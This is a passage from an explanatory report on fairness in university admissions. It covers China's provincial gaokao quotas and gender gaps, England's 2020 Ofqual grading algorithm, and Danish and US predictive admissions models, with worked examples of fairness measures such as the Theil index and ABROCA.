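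Women who are admitted may not gain as much as men. Aguirre, Matta and Montoya (2022), in *Joining the Old Boys' Club*, used Chile's admission cut-offs to estimate how enrolling in technology or engineering, rather than the humanities, arts or social sciences, affects earnings and employment. People who just reach a cut-off are otherwise much like those who just miss it, so later differences between them are probably due to the degree. By ages 29 to 38, enrolling in technology or engineering had raised men's earnings by 81% and their employment by 30%, but had no effect on women's. The women in this comparison were close to the cut-off, as are the women a bonus or an extra place would admit. These women may value the work for other reasons, and employers may treat today's graduates better, but changing the scoring rule cannot by itself give women the same return on the degree as men.

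## China: provincial quotas and the gender gap under a gender-blind rule

Chile ranks all its applicants together and then adds places for women. In China, each university divides its places among the provinces before the entrance exam, and applicants compete only with others from their own province. Ordinary universities admit students without regard to gender, yet women enter elite universities less often than equally qualified men.

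About 12.9 million people registered for the 2026 gaokao, China's college entrance exam, down from 13.35 million in 2025, according to Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese students to participate in annual college entrance exam* (2026). Caixin Global's *Fewer Students Are Taking China's College Entrance Exam* (2026) puts the 2025 admission rate at 80%, including shorter vocational courses. In 2024, 36.5% of candidates got into a four-year degree program. The dispute about regional fairness mostly concerns the much smaller number of places at elite universities.

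### How a province gets its places

Each year, every university plans how many students it will take from each province in each subject, and sends the plan to the government department that supervises it. Chan, Wang and Zhao (2020), in *The Institution of Merit*, describe universities as largely free to choose these quotas, although they seldom change them much from year to year. According to *Education Opportunities for Rural Areas* (2024), however, the central government's education ministry and state planning commission decide how many students each college may take from each province, based on the number of exam takers, the admission rate and the college's capacity.

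Universities publish their quotas before the exam in June. Applicants learn their scores and submit a list of preferences, and their province then places them using a variant of deferred acceptance.

Families cannot easily move to a province with better odds. About 95% of candidates take the exam in the province of their *hukou*, or household registration. Children of migrants who attend school in Beijing without local registration must return to their home province for the exam (Fu, 2018, *Regional Inequalities in Chinese College Admissions*). Registration also affects access to health care, welfare and jobs. Howlett (2023, *Zachary Howlett Testimony*), writing for a US congressional commission, calls this "a de facto two-tier system of citizenship" and describes the gaokao as the only realistic way for many rural people to become full urban citizens.

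### One score, two results

A university's cut-off score can differ from province to province, so a score that is high enough in one may be too low in another. If average scores differ between provinces, cut-offs will differ even when a university takes the same share of candidates from each, so a lower cut-off doesn't necessarily mean that the university favors that province.

Suppose two provinces have equal numbers of candidates, who all take the same exam papers. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 points in both, but the average is 440 in one and 410 in the other.

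| | Higher-scoring province | Lower-scoring province |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs with equal quotas | 687 | 657 |
| Admitted per 10,000 candidates | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-off with one common standard | 676 | 676 |
| Admitted per 10,000 candidates | 16 | 4 |

With equal quotas, the cut-off is 657 points in the lower-scoring province and 687 in the other, so an applicant with 670 points is admitted from the first but not from the second. Equal quotas give both provinces the same admission rate (demographic parity), while a common cut-off treats applicants with the same score alike. A university cannot do both when average scores differ. Under the common cut-off, a 30-point difference in average scores produces a fourfold difference in admission rates.

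Raw cut-offs are even harder to interpret when exam papers differ between provinces. In 2013, 16 provinces set their own. By 2016, 26 provinces shared a national curriculum, but each could choose among three sets of questions per subject and organized its own marking. A cut-off of 640 in one province might therefore be easier to reach than 620 in another. Almost all provinces now use papers from the education ministry, according to *Accessibility to Higher Education and Inter-regional Mobility* (2026).

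Converting each cut-off into a rank, such as the top 0.1% of a province's candidates, avoids this problem. Ranks measure how competitive admission is within a province, but two applicants with the same rank are not necessarily equally well prepared, because the top 0.1% in a province with poor schools may have learned less than the top 0.1% elsewhere.

### Measuring regional inequality

The simplest measure is the number of places per 10,000 exam takers. Chan and colleagues calculated admission rates for 27 provinces from 2013 to 2015 at universities in Project 211, a government program that gave extra money to 112 leading institutions. These universities admitted 1,175 of every 10,000 exam takers in the four provinces with the highest rates (Qinghai, Tianjin, Beijing and Shanghai) and 337 in the five with the lowest.

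Another measure divides a province's share of places by its share of candidates. A province with 8% of the candidates and 4% of the places has a ratio of 0.5. This ratio equals the province's admission rate divided by the national rate. It was almost 2 for the top four provinces combined and a little over 0.5 for the bottom five.

Both measures depend on which universities they cover. Fu obtained student rosters for 2006 to 2013 from Tsinghua, which is one of China's two most prestigious universities, along with Peking University. Students from Beijing were 30 times as likely to attend as students from Henan, a populous inland province. Published quotas would have understated this gap because they leave out students admitted by other routes, such as winning academic olympiads, who come disproportionately from wealthy provinces. In Chan and colleagues' data, ordinary admissions filled only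 about 70% of places.

With many provinces, it helps to have a single number for overall inequality. The Theil index, named after the economist Henri Theil, is

T = Σ yᵢ × ln(yᵢ / pᵢ)

where yᵢ is group i's share of places and pᵢ its share of candidates or of the population. The index is zero when every group's share of places matches its share of people. Its main attraction is that it splits exactly into inequality between larger groups and inequality within them. Researchers can use it to find out, for example, how much of the inequality among provinces lies between coastal and inland China and how much lies among provinces on the coast or among those inland.

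The same calculation works for urban and rural areas, with women and men as the groups within each. *Urban/Rural Disparities in Access to Elite Higher Education* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the figures for students who entered Tsinghua in 2016. The population shares in the table are derived from the paper's ratios.

| | Share of entrants | Share of population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
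| Urban men | 54.3% | 29% | 1.85 |
| Urban women | 28.8% | 28% | 1.03 |
| Rural men | 13.1% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Rural women | 3.8% | 21% | 0.18 |

The Theil index for the four groups is 0.21. To find the part between city and countryside, ignore gender and use only the two totals:

0.831 × ln(0.831 / 0.574) + 0.169 × ln(0.169 / 0.427) = 0.15

The remaining 0.06 is inequality between women and men who live in the same kind of place, so place accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Splitting the population by gender first gives almost the same result.

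The part within each place, 0.06, is the average of the index for women and men in the cities (0.04) and in the countryside (0.15), weighted by each place's share of entrants. Rural students are only 17% of entrants, but the gap between rural women and men is so wide that it accounts for more than 40% of the 0.06.

These figures compare entrants with the whole population, so they also reflect what happened before the exam. A girl who left a village school at 15 lowers the ratio for rural women, even though no university considered her.

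### What cut-offs reveal about universities' motives

Many people in China believe that universities in Beijing and Shanghai favor local applicants. Chan and colleagues found a way to test this without assuming that scores from different provinces are comparable. They assume that a university divides its places so as to get the students it values most. If the last student it admitted from Henan were worth more to it than the last one from Beijing, it would gain by moving a place from Beijing to Henan. It stops moving places when the last student from each province is worth the same. For university j and every province i it recruits from,

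value of a student from i at the cut-off + j's own preference for i = the same total

The first term is the value that all universities place on such a student, and the second is anything specific to this university, including a bias toward its home province.

Suppose universities outside Beijing and Henan have average cut-offs of 600 for Beijing applicants and 640 for Henan applicants. They evidently treat a 600 from Beijing as equivalent to a 640 from Henan, however the two exam papers differ. A Beijing university with the same two cut-offs has no home bias. If its cut-offs are 590 and 640, it favors Beijing applicants by 10 points.

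Chan and colleagues studied admission cut-offs at 107 universities from 2013 to 2016. They found very little bias toward local applicants overall, and none at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. However, universities in both rich and poor provinces preferred applicants from richer provinces. In a simulation, removing this shared preference made the distribution of elite places much more equal, while removing the bias toward local applicants had almost no effect.

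Many students attend a university in their own province because they prefer to stay close to home. When Chan and colleagues removed this preference in another simulation, students from Beijing and Shanghai took an even larger share of elite places because more of them were willing to study elsewhere.

The shared preference for richer provinces could reflect ability, since these provinces spend more on schools, or a prejudice that universities everywhere hold. Either would produce the same cut-offs, so the model cannot distinguish between them. An outcome test on students who only just got in could help. If those from richer provinces did worse, the preference would be hard to justify on academic grounds.

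The model also depends on universities choosing their own quotas. If the ministry sets them, or if universities mostly repeat last year's plan, the cut-offs partly reflect government policy or habit. Qinghai, which had the highest admission rate, is a remote and thinly populated province on the Tibetan border. A preference for rich provinces is unlikely to explain this, so the government's aims for western China probably matter too.

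### Rural students and the special plans

Since 2012 the government has also required elite universities to set places aside for applicants from poor and rural areas. There are now three special plans: a national one, a local one run by each province, and one run by the universities. According to 陈's (2026) Q&A for applicants, *2026高考咨询Q&A丨考生最关心的100个问题集锦·投档录取篇(下)*, the national plan generally requires only the ordinary minimum score for undergraduate admission, while the universities' plan has a higher minimum and individual universities can require more.

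Peking University requires much higher scores. In Henan in 2026, applicants under its special plan had to score at least 110 points above that higher line for physics-track programs and at least 70 points above it for history-track programs, according to the Henan provincial government's *2026年高校专项、高水平运动队招生专业信息* (2026). Each program offered only one or two places, such as two in applied psychology and one in urban planning.

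Wen and colleagues studied whether such policies improved rural students' access to Tsinghua, which started its own plan for poor rural applicants in 2011. They divided the urban and rural shares of students by each group's share of the national population, then divided the urban result by the rural one. They conclude that the policies very likely narrowed the gap.

| | Rural share of Tsinghua students | Rural share of population | Urban ratio divided by rural ratio |
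|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | – | 71.0% | 11.96 |
| 2010 | 21.9% | 50.1% | 3.58 |
| 2013 | 19.6% | 46.3% | 3.54 |
| 2016 | 16.9% | 42.7% | 3.65 |

In their own figures, the gap shrank by about 70% between 1995 and 2010, before any of these plans existed, and then stayed about the same. The rural share of students fell after 2010 because people were leaving the countryside, and it fell at almost exactly the rate needed to leave the gap unchanged. The comparison with 1995 is uncertain because the older figures come from the university's archives and the later ones from surveys of 752 to 3,517 students a year.

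The special plans may still have kept the gap from widening, but one university's yearly figures are not enough to establish that. Wen and colleagues report that leading universities had to reserve at least 2% of their places for rural students and in practice gave about 10% to students from rural and poor areas.

### The dispute over quotas

The main argument for quotas is that schools are unequal. Less money is spent on educating pupils in poorer provinces, and a common cut-off would give most places at elite universities to the provinces with the best schools. Chan and colleagues therefore doubt that replacing quotas with one national exam would make access more equal. Supporters of quotas also want every province to have a route into the universities that train much of the country's elite.

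Critics object that an applicant can be rejected with a score that would have been enough in another province, even though she did not choose where her family is registered. A province is also a crude measure of disadvantage. A lower cut-off for a whole province helps the child of a doctor in the provincial capital as much as a farmer's child, and probably more, since the doctor's child is more likely to be close to the cut-off. The special plans are less open to this objection than provincial quotas, because they select applicants from rural or poor areas within a province.

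The quotas also fit poorly with the defense that they make up for weak schools. Henan has far fewer elite places per candidate than Beijing, when it should have more if that were their purpose. Fu objects that universities do not explain how they set each province's quota, and suggests that they start by publishing their reasons.

Changing the quotas is difficult because the number of places is fixed, so giving more to one province means taking some from another. In 2016 the education ministry moved places from more developed provinces to central and western China, with large cuts for Jiangsu and Hubei, according to the British Council. Parents in Nanjing, Jiangsu's capital, and in other cities protested that May. Jiangsu is prosperous and has several good universities, but its students already had a hard time getting into Tsinghua, so their parents had some reason not to feel privileged.

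The government is now trying to avoid such conflicts by adding places. China's education plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for at least 100,000 more undergraduate places at its leading universities. Xinhua's *China to expand higher education in populous, central-western regions* (2026) reports that six of nine new universities the ministry approved in January 2026 will be in populous provinces. More places would raise everyone's chances of admission, but the ratios between provinces' chances would not change if universities divided the new places among provinces in the old proportions.

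Caixin Global's *China's Shifting Demographics Set to Reshape College Admissions* (2026) predicts that falling birth rates will make admission easier in the northeast, which has many universities and a shrinking population, while 11 populous provinces, including Henan and Hebei, will remain under severe pressure. Researchers quoted in the article want the government to adjust quotas as the number of young people changes.

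### Women's applications to elite universities

The education ministry has told universities not to set gender ratios for new students, except at military, defense and police institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *Call to end gender quotas in Chinese university admissions*. At other institutions, a woman and a man from the same province with the same score and the same list of choices should get the same result.

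Han, Kübler and colleagues (2025), in *The Gender Gap in Gender-Blind University Admissions*, linked administrative records of students' applications to a survey of their preferences and beliefs. Women were less likely to apply to elite universities than men with the same academic qualifications. Elite universities made up 19% of men's choices and 11% of women's, and they admitted 13% of the men and 7% of the women, as the Berlin School of Economics' *The Hidden Gender Gap in China's Gender-Blind University Admissions* summarizes the results. Women therefore chose these universities 0.58 times as often as men and entered them 0.54 times as often. Nearly all of the gap in admission was already present in the lists. (The comparison is approximate, because the first pair of figures counts choices and the second counts people.)

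Han and colleagues found that women chose elite universities less often than men largely because women were more likely to apply to universities close to home and to universities that specialize in education. Dislike of risk or competition, lack of confidence, and underestimating the benefits of an elite degree did not explain the gap. Women also understood the admission procedure better than men did and made sounder strategic choices.

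Women's own wishes do not seem to explain this gap, since women and men reported similar preferences about where to study. But women were more likely to believe that their parents wanted them nearby and to believe that their parents favored an education-focused university. They also followed their parents' perceived wishes more closely than men did. The gap was concentrated among students who strongly agreed with stereotypes such as "girls should stay near family" and disappeared among those who did not.

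This goes further than the ten-system study by Ahimbisibwe and colleagues, which measured the choice gap but could not separate applicants' wishes from their parents'. The evidence still depends on students' own accounts of themselves and their families. A daughter who wants to stay near home may assume that her parents want the same, and one who has heard their view for years may no longer know which preference is her own. Students who hold strong stereotypes may also differ in other ways. If more of them come from poorer families, for instance, the cost of living far away could explain part of the gap, and changing their beliefs would not remove that part.

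Like Berkeley's departments, the Chinese rule can treat each application equally while gender affects admission through what people apply for. A bonus for women like the one Chilean researchers have simulated would do little here, because many of the women in question already have the scores for an elite university but listed a different university.

Comparing women and men with equal scores also leaves out differences in how they got those scores. Cai and colleagues found that women do worse relative to men on the real gaokao than on a mock exam. Women are also less likely to retake the gaokao. In *Gender Differences in Reactions to Failure in High-Stakes Competition*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied retakes in Ningxia, also the setting of the ten-system study. Just missing the cut-off for second-tier universities raised the chance of retaking the exam the next year by 8 percentage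 points, and retaking it improved results substantially. A man who gains points by retaking the exam may therefore have a higher recorded score than an equally able woman who accepts her first result.

### Where place and gender meet

The Tsinghua figures suggest that living in the countryside reduces women's chances more than men's. Relative to their numbers in the population, urban men were about 3 times as likely as rural men to be at Tsinghua in 2016, while urban women were nearly 6 times as likely as rural women. If the two disadvantages simply multiplied, the ratio for rural women would be

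0.60 × (1.03 / 1.85) = 0.33

The actual ratio was 0.18, so there were only about half as many rural women as this calculation predicts. Tsinghua is known for engineering, which helps explain why it has fewer women overall, but this explains the shortfall among rural women only if they avoid engineering more than urban women do. Family background may also matter more for daughters, since women at Tsinghua were significantly more likely than men to have a mother with higher education.

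The findings of Han and colleagues suggest another reason. A woman in Beijing who stays near home to please her parents can choose among 26 Project 211 universities in the city. A woman in Henan who does the same has almost no elite university nearby, so she is likely to miss out on an elite education, and her province's quotas at universities in Beijing and Shanghai don't help her. If this explanation is right, the gender gap in applications should be wider in provinces with few elite universities, which researchers could check with the same kind of linked records.

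The special plans take account of where applicants live but not their gender. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend support specifically for rural women. If universities filled their special places with rural women and men in the proportions found at Tsinghua in 2016, more than three quarters would go to men.

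## England, 2020: grades assigned by a statistical model

In China, a province's quota limits how many of its applicants an elite university admits. In 2020, a statistical model limited English schools in a similar way by estimating how many of their students should get each grade in each subject. English universities choose applicants mainly by their A levels, exams that most students take in three subjects at about 18. Grades run from A* to E, with U for a fail. On March 18, 2020, the government canceled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. It told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to arrange grades without exams and keep the national distribution of grades similar to earlier years.

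### What teachers predicted

Ofqual asked schools to predict the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank the students within each grade. It wanted the ranking because teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' predictions had been right, a third too high and a sixth too low.

In 2020, teachers predicted an A or A* for 37.7% of A-level entries, up from the 25.2% that earned one in 2019, according to Ofqual's technical report on the model, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day.

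A teacher can also overpredict a class without misjudging anyone in it. If ten students each have a 60% chance of a B and a 40% chance of a C, a teacher who predicts the most likely grade for each will predict ten Bs, but only about six students would get a B in an exam. Nobody knows in advance which six, so a method that lowers four of the grades will probably lower some of the wrong ones.

### The formula

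For each subject at each school, the model estimated the share of students who should get a particular grade or better:

P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

This simplifies to P = C + r(q − p).

- C is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in the previous three years.
- q and p adjust for a class that is stronger or weaker than earlier ones. Both come from a national table of how students with given results at GCSE, the exams at 16, later did in the subject. Applying the table to this year's students gives q, and applying it to the school's past students gives p.
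- r is the share of students whose GCSE results are on record. If the share differs between this year's students and past ones, the model uses the lower figure.

Suppose 20% of a school's past students got an A or better. The national table predicts 25% for this year's class and 18% for the earlier ones, and 90% of students have GCSE results on record. Then

P = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × (20% + 25% − 18%) = 26.3%

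Only the difference between q and p matters. A school that had usually done worse than the national table predicted would therefore do equally badly under the model, even if its teaching had improved.

### From a distribution to individual grades

Teachers' predicted grades do not appear in the formula. In larger classes, the model used only teachers' rankings of their students and assigned the estimated grades from the top down. The table shows Ofqual's example of a class of 35.

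| Grade | Estimated share at this grade or better | Students who get this grade, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 35 |

The student ranked last would fail, even if the teacher had predicted a C, because about one in twenty of the school's earlier students had failed. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could move students close to a boundary up or down a grade.

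The same method could limit the grade of a strong student at a school with weak past results. Suppose nobody there has earned an A* in the subject for three years. This year's class of 30 resembles the earlier ones, except that it has one student in the top tenth of GCSE results in place of one in the fifth tenth. In Ofqual's example of a national table, 36.1% of students in the top tenth and 0.5% of those in the fifth got an A*. This difference raises q above p by 35.6 / 30, or about 1.2 percentage points. The model then predicts an A* for 1.2% of the 30 students, which is 0.36 of a student and rounds to zero. Before the national adjustment, she can get at most an A, although more than a third of students in her GCSE tenth got an A* in the example table. A weak student at a school with strong past results could gain in the same way.

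### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students take a subject, so Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions there. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of students this year (a) and in the past data (b):

n = 2ab / (a + b)

If n was below 5, or the school had no past results in the subject, students got their teachers' grades. If n was above 15, the model alone determined the grades. Between 5 and 15, the weight on teachers' predictions fell steadily from 100% to zero as n rose. For a class of 8 at a school with 24 past students, n was 12, so the teachers' predictions had a weight of 30%.

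Students in small classes benefited because teachers' predictions were generous. In German, where about 70% of schools had an n below 5, the share of students with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, where 9% of schools had an n below 5, it was 0.4 points above. Ofqual had foreseen this and could have kept the national totals down by lowering grades in larger classes, but it decided that this would be unfair to the students in them.

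The exception probably also explains why private schools, which tend to have small classes, gained the most. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which often teach large groups. Ofqual said these differences were similar to those in a typical year, but in 2019 no type of school's share had changed by more than 1.9 points.

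### Grades lowered and average gaps

The model set 39.1% of A-level grades, about 281,000, below the teachers' predictions. It lowered 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more, left 58.7% unchanged and raised about 2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the prediction. However, a student whose university offer depended on a particular grade could lose the place if that grade was lowered by one.

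Ofqual then compared results under the model with earlier exam results. The table gives the share of grades at A or above. (The figures for gender and deprivation cover 30 subjects and leave out mathematics.)

| Group | 2019 exams | 2020 model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25.5% | 26.5% | +1.0 |
| Men | 23.4% | 23.6% | +0.2 |
| Least deprived third | 27.6% | 28.3% | +0.7 |
| Most deprived third | 20.0% | 21.0% | +1.0 |
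| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |
| South East | 28.3% | 30.7% | +2.4 |
| West Midlands | 22.0% | 24.2% | +2.2 |

The gap between private and comprehensive schools grew from 24.1 to 26.8 points, but the ratio between them stayed at about 2.2. Between private schools and the colleges, both the gap and the ratio grew. Increases across the nine regions ranged from 1.8 points in the North West to 3.4 in the East Midlands.

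Ofqual also checked whether the model had put able students from poor areas at a disadvantage. Among students with high GCSE results, the share of grades at A or above rose by 3.8 points in the most deprived third and 3.7 points in the least deprived. The gap between students who were and were not eligible for free school meals widened from 6.1 to 7.1 points, but it had been 6.8 points in 2018. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias.

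### Fair averages and wrong individual grades

These averages could hold even if many students received the wrong grade. Suppose the model grades 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and in each group it gives 200 people one grade lower than they would have earned in an exam and 200 people one grade higher. The average for each group and the gap between the groups are then exactly right, but 800 of the 2,000 students have the wrong grade.

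The model gave each school roughly its past results, so it was also likely to keep most group averages stable. If every school in a region repeats its earlier grade distribution, the region does too. Finding little change in regional gaps therefore mainly confirmed that the model worked as intended. Comparing the gaps with those of earlier years could show whether the model had widened them, but not whether they had been fair to begin with.

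The free-school-meals comparison is similarly limited because it averages students the model held back with students it helped, who could attend the same school. Two equally able students could also get different grades because their schools had different past results. This conflicts with individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people.

### Ofqual's defense and the critics' reply

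Ofqual argued that accepting teachers' predictions would have been unfair too. Some schools had used their past results to keep predictions realistic, while others had not, so students at cautious schools would have lost out to equally able students at generous ones. A sudden jump in top grades would also have made the 2020 results hard to compare with other years, and universities rely on a fairly stable number of high grades.

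It also defended the model's accuracy. In a test on 2019 data that left out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It predicted the exact grade about as often as exam grades match a senior examiner's judgment. But the test assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly, so the model was probably less accurate in practice.

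Critics objected that accuracy across all students did little for those who received the wrong grade. The comparison with exam marking is also imperfect, because a marking error can affect any student, while the model's errors were especially likely to disadvantage the best students at historically weak schools.

Grades were also hard to appeal. Normally a student can ask for a review of the marking, but in 2020 there was no exam paper to review, and a student had little way to show that her school's past results were a poor guide to her own ability. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, but these came too late for most courses starting that year.

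Students received the model's grades on August 13. Lee, Stringer and Zanini later wrote in Ofqual's *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* that the approach "did not command public confidence". Within a week, Ofqual told the exam boards to give each student the higher of the teacher's and the model's grade. About two thirds of A-level students had at least one result raised, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021).

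### What later reviews found

Lee and colleagues compared the teachers' predicted grades, the model's grades and the final grades with results from 2018 and 2019. The model's grades kept the gaps between groups closest to those in the earlier years, but the final grades changed the gaps only slightly. At GCSE, about 6,300 entries may have received unusually generous grades in all three sets. These entries came from students with low earlier results, most of whom were at private schools.

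*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that when teachers' predictions replaced exams, grades rose most at schools with weaker past results. These were the schools where the model was most likely to hold down students' grades. Their teachers may also have been more optimistic, and without exams there is no way to tell how much of the rise the students would have earned.

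Another study, Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), looked at students whose model grades, totalled across all their A levels, were at least three grades lower than their teachers had predicted. It concluded that students from poorer families had been treated fairly. That addresses the complaint about deprivation, but a student who lost three grades could still have been badly treated, whatever her family's income.

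### Gender gaps under teachers' grades

Women got more top grades than men overall, but before 2020 men had done better than women with similar GCSE results and backgrounds. In ten popular subjects, men's adjusted lead was 0.16 of a grade in 2018 and 0.11 in 2019, and it disappeared under the model in 2020. Ofqual saw this as the continuation of a trend, although the drop was more than twice the previous year's. In mathematics, which Ofqual analyzed separately, men kept a lead of about a third of a grade, much as in 2018.

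Replacing the model's grades with teachers' predictions made little difference to this result. Lee and colleagues found that men's adjusted lead had disappeared under all three sets of grades. The model did not use students' gender, but teachers' judgments still influenced the gender gap because their rankings decided who in a mixed class got the top grades. Lee and colleagues thought that women's attainment had really improved relative to men's, because nothing similar happened at GCSE, where systematic bias in women's favor should also have appeared. Alternatively, teachers may have considered work over the whole course, on which women tend to do better than on exams.

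In 2021 teachers set the grades again. *Student level equalities analysis for GCSE and A level summer 2021* explains that this time they assessed what students had learned instead of forecasting an exam result. Across England, Wales and Northern Ireland, women's lead in the share of grades at A or above grew that year. It shrank after exams returned in 2022, and by 2025 men were narrowly ahead. These figures do not adjust for GCSE results, but they suggest that the form of assessment caused at least part of the change. They do not show that teachers were biased toward women, because exams may equally have understated what women could do.

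## Denmark and the United States: predictive and language models in admissions

England's model based students' grades largely on their schools' past results. Danish researchers have tested models that use a student's own school grades to predict whether the student will complete a degree. In the United States, some universities already show admissions staff a computed score, which usually predicts the university's own decision. Language models can also rate essays and applications directly, but most research on whether they treat women and men alike is about hiring.

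### Denmark: predicting who will finish

Danish applicants list up to eight degree programs, and a central office places them by a form of deferred acceptance. Each program ranks its applicants in two ways. Under Quota 1, it ranks everyone by average high school grades. Under Quota 2, applicants can also ask university staff to assess them on criteria such as work experience, an essay or an admission test.

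In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 376,802 students who entered higher education from 2006 to 2016, then tested them on 47,404 who entered in 2017. The models predicted whether each student would complete their program. The main version used only school grades, subjects and the program entered, because Danish law requires academic and objective criteria. The researchers compared logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees (which combine many small decision trees) and two neural networks, an LSTM and a transformer, that process a student's record as a sequence of events.

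Accuracy was measured by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen student who graduated above a randomly chosen student who dropped out. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model gives 100%.

They also simulated a 10% cut in places, which the Danish government had recently ordered for universities. For each method, they removed the lowest-ranked tenth of students in every program. All of these students had in fact enrolled, so the researchers knew which of them had graduated.

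| Ranking method | AUC | Graduates among the 4,025 turned away | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rankings | 64.6% (grades only) | 2,281 | 56.7% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% | 1,904 | 47.3% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 68.5% | 1,890 | 47.0% |
| LSTM | 67.4% | 1,863 | 46.3% |
| Transformer | 69.6% | 1,768 | 43.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any model, even a simple one. Logistic regression, the simplest, would have kept 377 more future graduates than the current rankings, and the transformer would have kept another 136. But 44% of the students the transformer turned away graduated. If students had been turned away at random, 70 to 75% of them would have been graduates, since the dropout rate is 25 to 30%. The models predict graduation better than chance or grade averages do, but a low score is weak evidence that a particular student will drop out.

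The models also predicted graduation better than university staff did, without the essays and CVs that staff had read. Among students admitted through Quota 2, 64.5% of those whom staff had ranked lowest graduated, compared with 58.0% of those whom logistic regression ranked lowest. Staff assessment is not necessarily a worse predictor than average grades. Students who ask for an assessment are older and graduate more often, so any method of rejecting some of them will turn away more people who would have graduated.

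The models identified likely dropouts about equally well in every field, while average grades worked less well in fields such as health and education. Replacing grades with a model would therefore probably improve selection most in those fields. There were too few Quota 2 students to compare staff rankings by field.

The simulation covers only students who got in, so it shows which of them a smaller program might turn away, but not whether selecting with the models would have admitted better students from among the rejected. Using a model could also change how students behave before admission. The programs on an applicant's list were among the most useful inputs, raising the transformer's AUC to 70.5%. But if the list affected the score, applicants would have a reason to misstate their preferences, a problem deferred acceptance is meant to avoid. Even a model based only on grades could lead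 pupils to choose subjects for their effect on the prediction.

A 2023 brief from CPH Tech Policy, written by two of the researchers about an earlier version of the study, suggests using the predictions to offer guidance to students at risk of dropping out. A mistaken prediction would then lead to an unnecessary meeting instead of the loss of a place.

### ABROCA and the gaps it misses

To compare fairness, Nielsen and colleagues needed a measure that works for rankings as well as for predicted probabilities, and chose ABROCA, short for Absolute Between-ROC Area. A ROC curve shows how a ranking performs at every possible cut-off. As the cut-off falls, a program admits more of the applicants who would succeed and more of those who would not. The curve plots the first share, the true positive rate, against the second, the false positive rate. ABROCA is the area between women's curve and men's:

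ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_women(t) − ROC_men(t)| dt

where t is the false positive rate. If the two groups' true positive rates differ by 4 percentage points on average when their false positive rates are equal, ABROCA is 0.04. At zero, the ranking separates future graduates from dropouts equally well in both groups.

In comparisons between men and women, logistic regression, the boosted trees and the transformer had ABROCA values similar to those of average grades and staff assessment. The LSTM had lower values, meaning it was fairer, especially for students admitted through Quota 2. The 2023 brief had found average grades slightly fairer than the models and staff assessment less fair than them. The ranking of the methods changed between versions of the study, so the small differences among them are weak grounds for choosing one.

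ABROCA would also miss a penalty like the one at St George's if it were the same for every woman, because each curve depends only on the order of applicants within a group. Suppose women and men have identical curves, so ABROCA is zero, and the same cut-off admits 80% of the applicants who would succeed and 20% of those who would not in each group. Taking half a standard deviation off every woman's score would reduce those shares to about 63% and 9% for women, if scores are normally distributed both among those who would succeed and among those who would not. The women would still be in the same order, so their curve would not move and ABROCA would remain zero.

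A calibration test would detect the penalty, because women would do better than men with the same score. Nielsen and colleagues ran such a test and found no violation of calibration for any model. However, the models violated equalized odds and demographic parity for nearly every characteristic tested, which is common for calibrated scores when base rates differ. Most of these gaps went against historically disadvantaged groups, but the gap by sex went against men. A university that used these predictions to cut its intake would therefore probably turn away a larger share of men than of women.

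ABROCA has two smaller weaknesses. It doesn't show which group the ranking serves worse, and it can't be negative, so chance differences raise it. In a program with only a few women, the curves for men and women will differ somewhat even if the ranking works equally well for both. The researchers calculated ABROCA for each program and averaged the results, which doesn't cancel out these differences.

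Sex and family background did little to improve the predictions. When the researchers added them, along with details such as which school a student had attended, logistic regression's AUC rose by 0.04 percentage points and the transformer's fell.

### American models trained on past decisions

The Danish models predict graduation, while several American systems predict whether the university will admit the applicant, which is closer to what the program at St George's did. One of the first was GRADE, which the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin began using for doctoral admissions in 2013. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, trained a logistic regression on the admissions committee's earlier decisions. The model estimated each new applicant's chance of admission and listed the parts of the file that had most affected the estimate. Reviewers could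 then spend most of their time on borderline cases. Waters and Miikkulainen reported in 2014 that GRADE reduced review time by at least 74%.

The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying it had become too difficult to maintain. Critics had objected that a model trained on past decisions would repeat any bias in them. Reviewers saved time by looking only briefly at applicants with low scores, which could make this problem worse if an able applicant scored low.

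More recently, a highly selective US university began using predictions in admissions after it stopped requiring test scores during the pandemic. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested how much these predictions affected reviewers, in an experiment on 19,545 applications from the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two similar models on the university's past decisions, one on a single year and the other on two. Both used school records, essays, activities and personal details, including gender and race. Staff saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers chose at random which model it came from.

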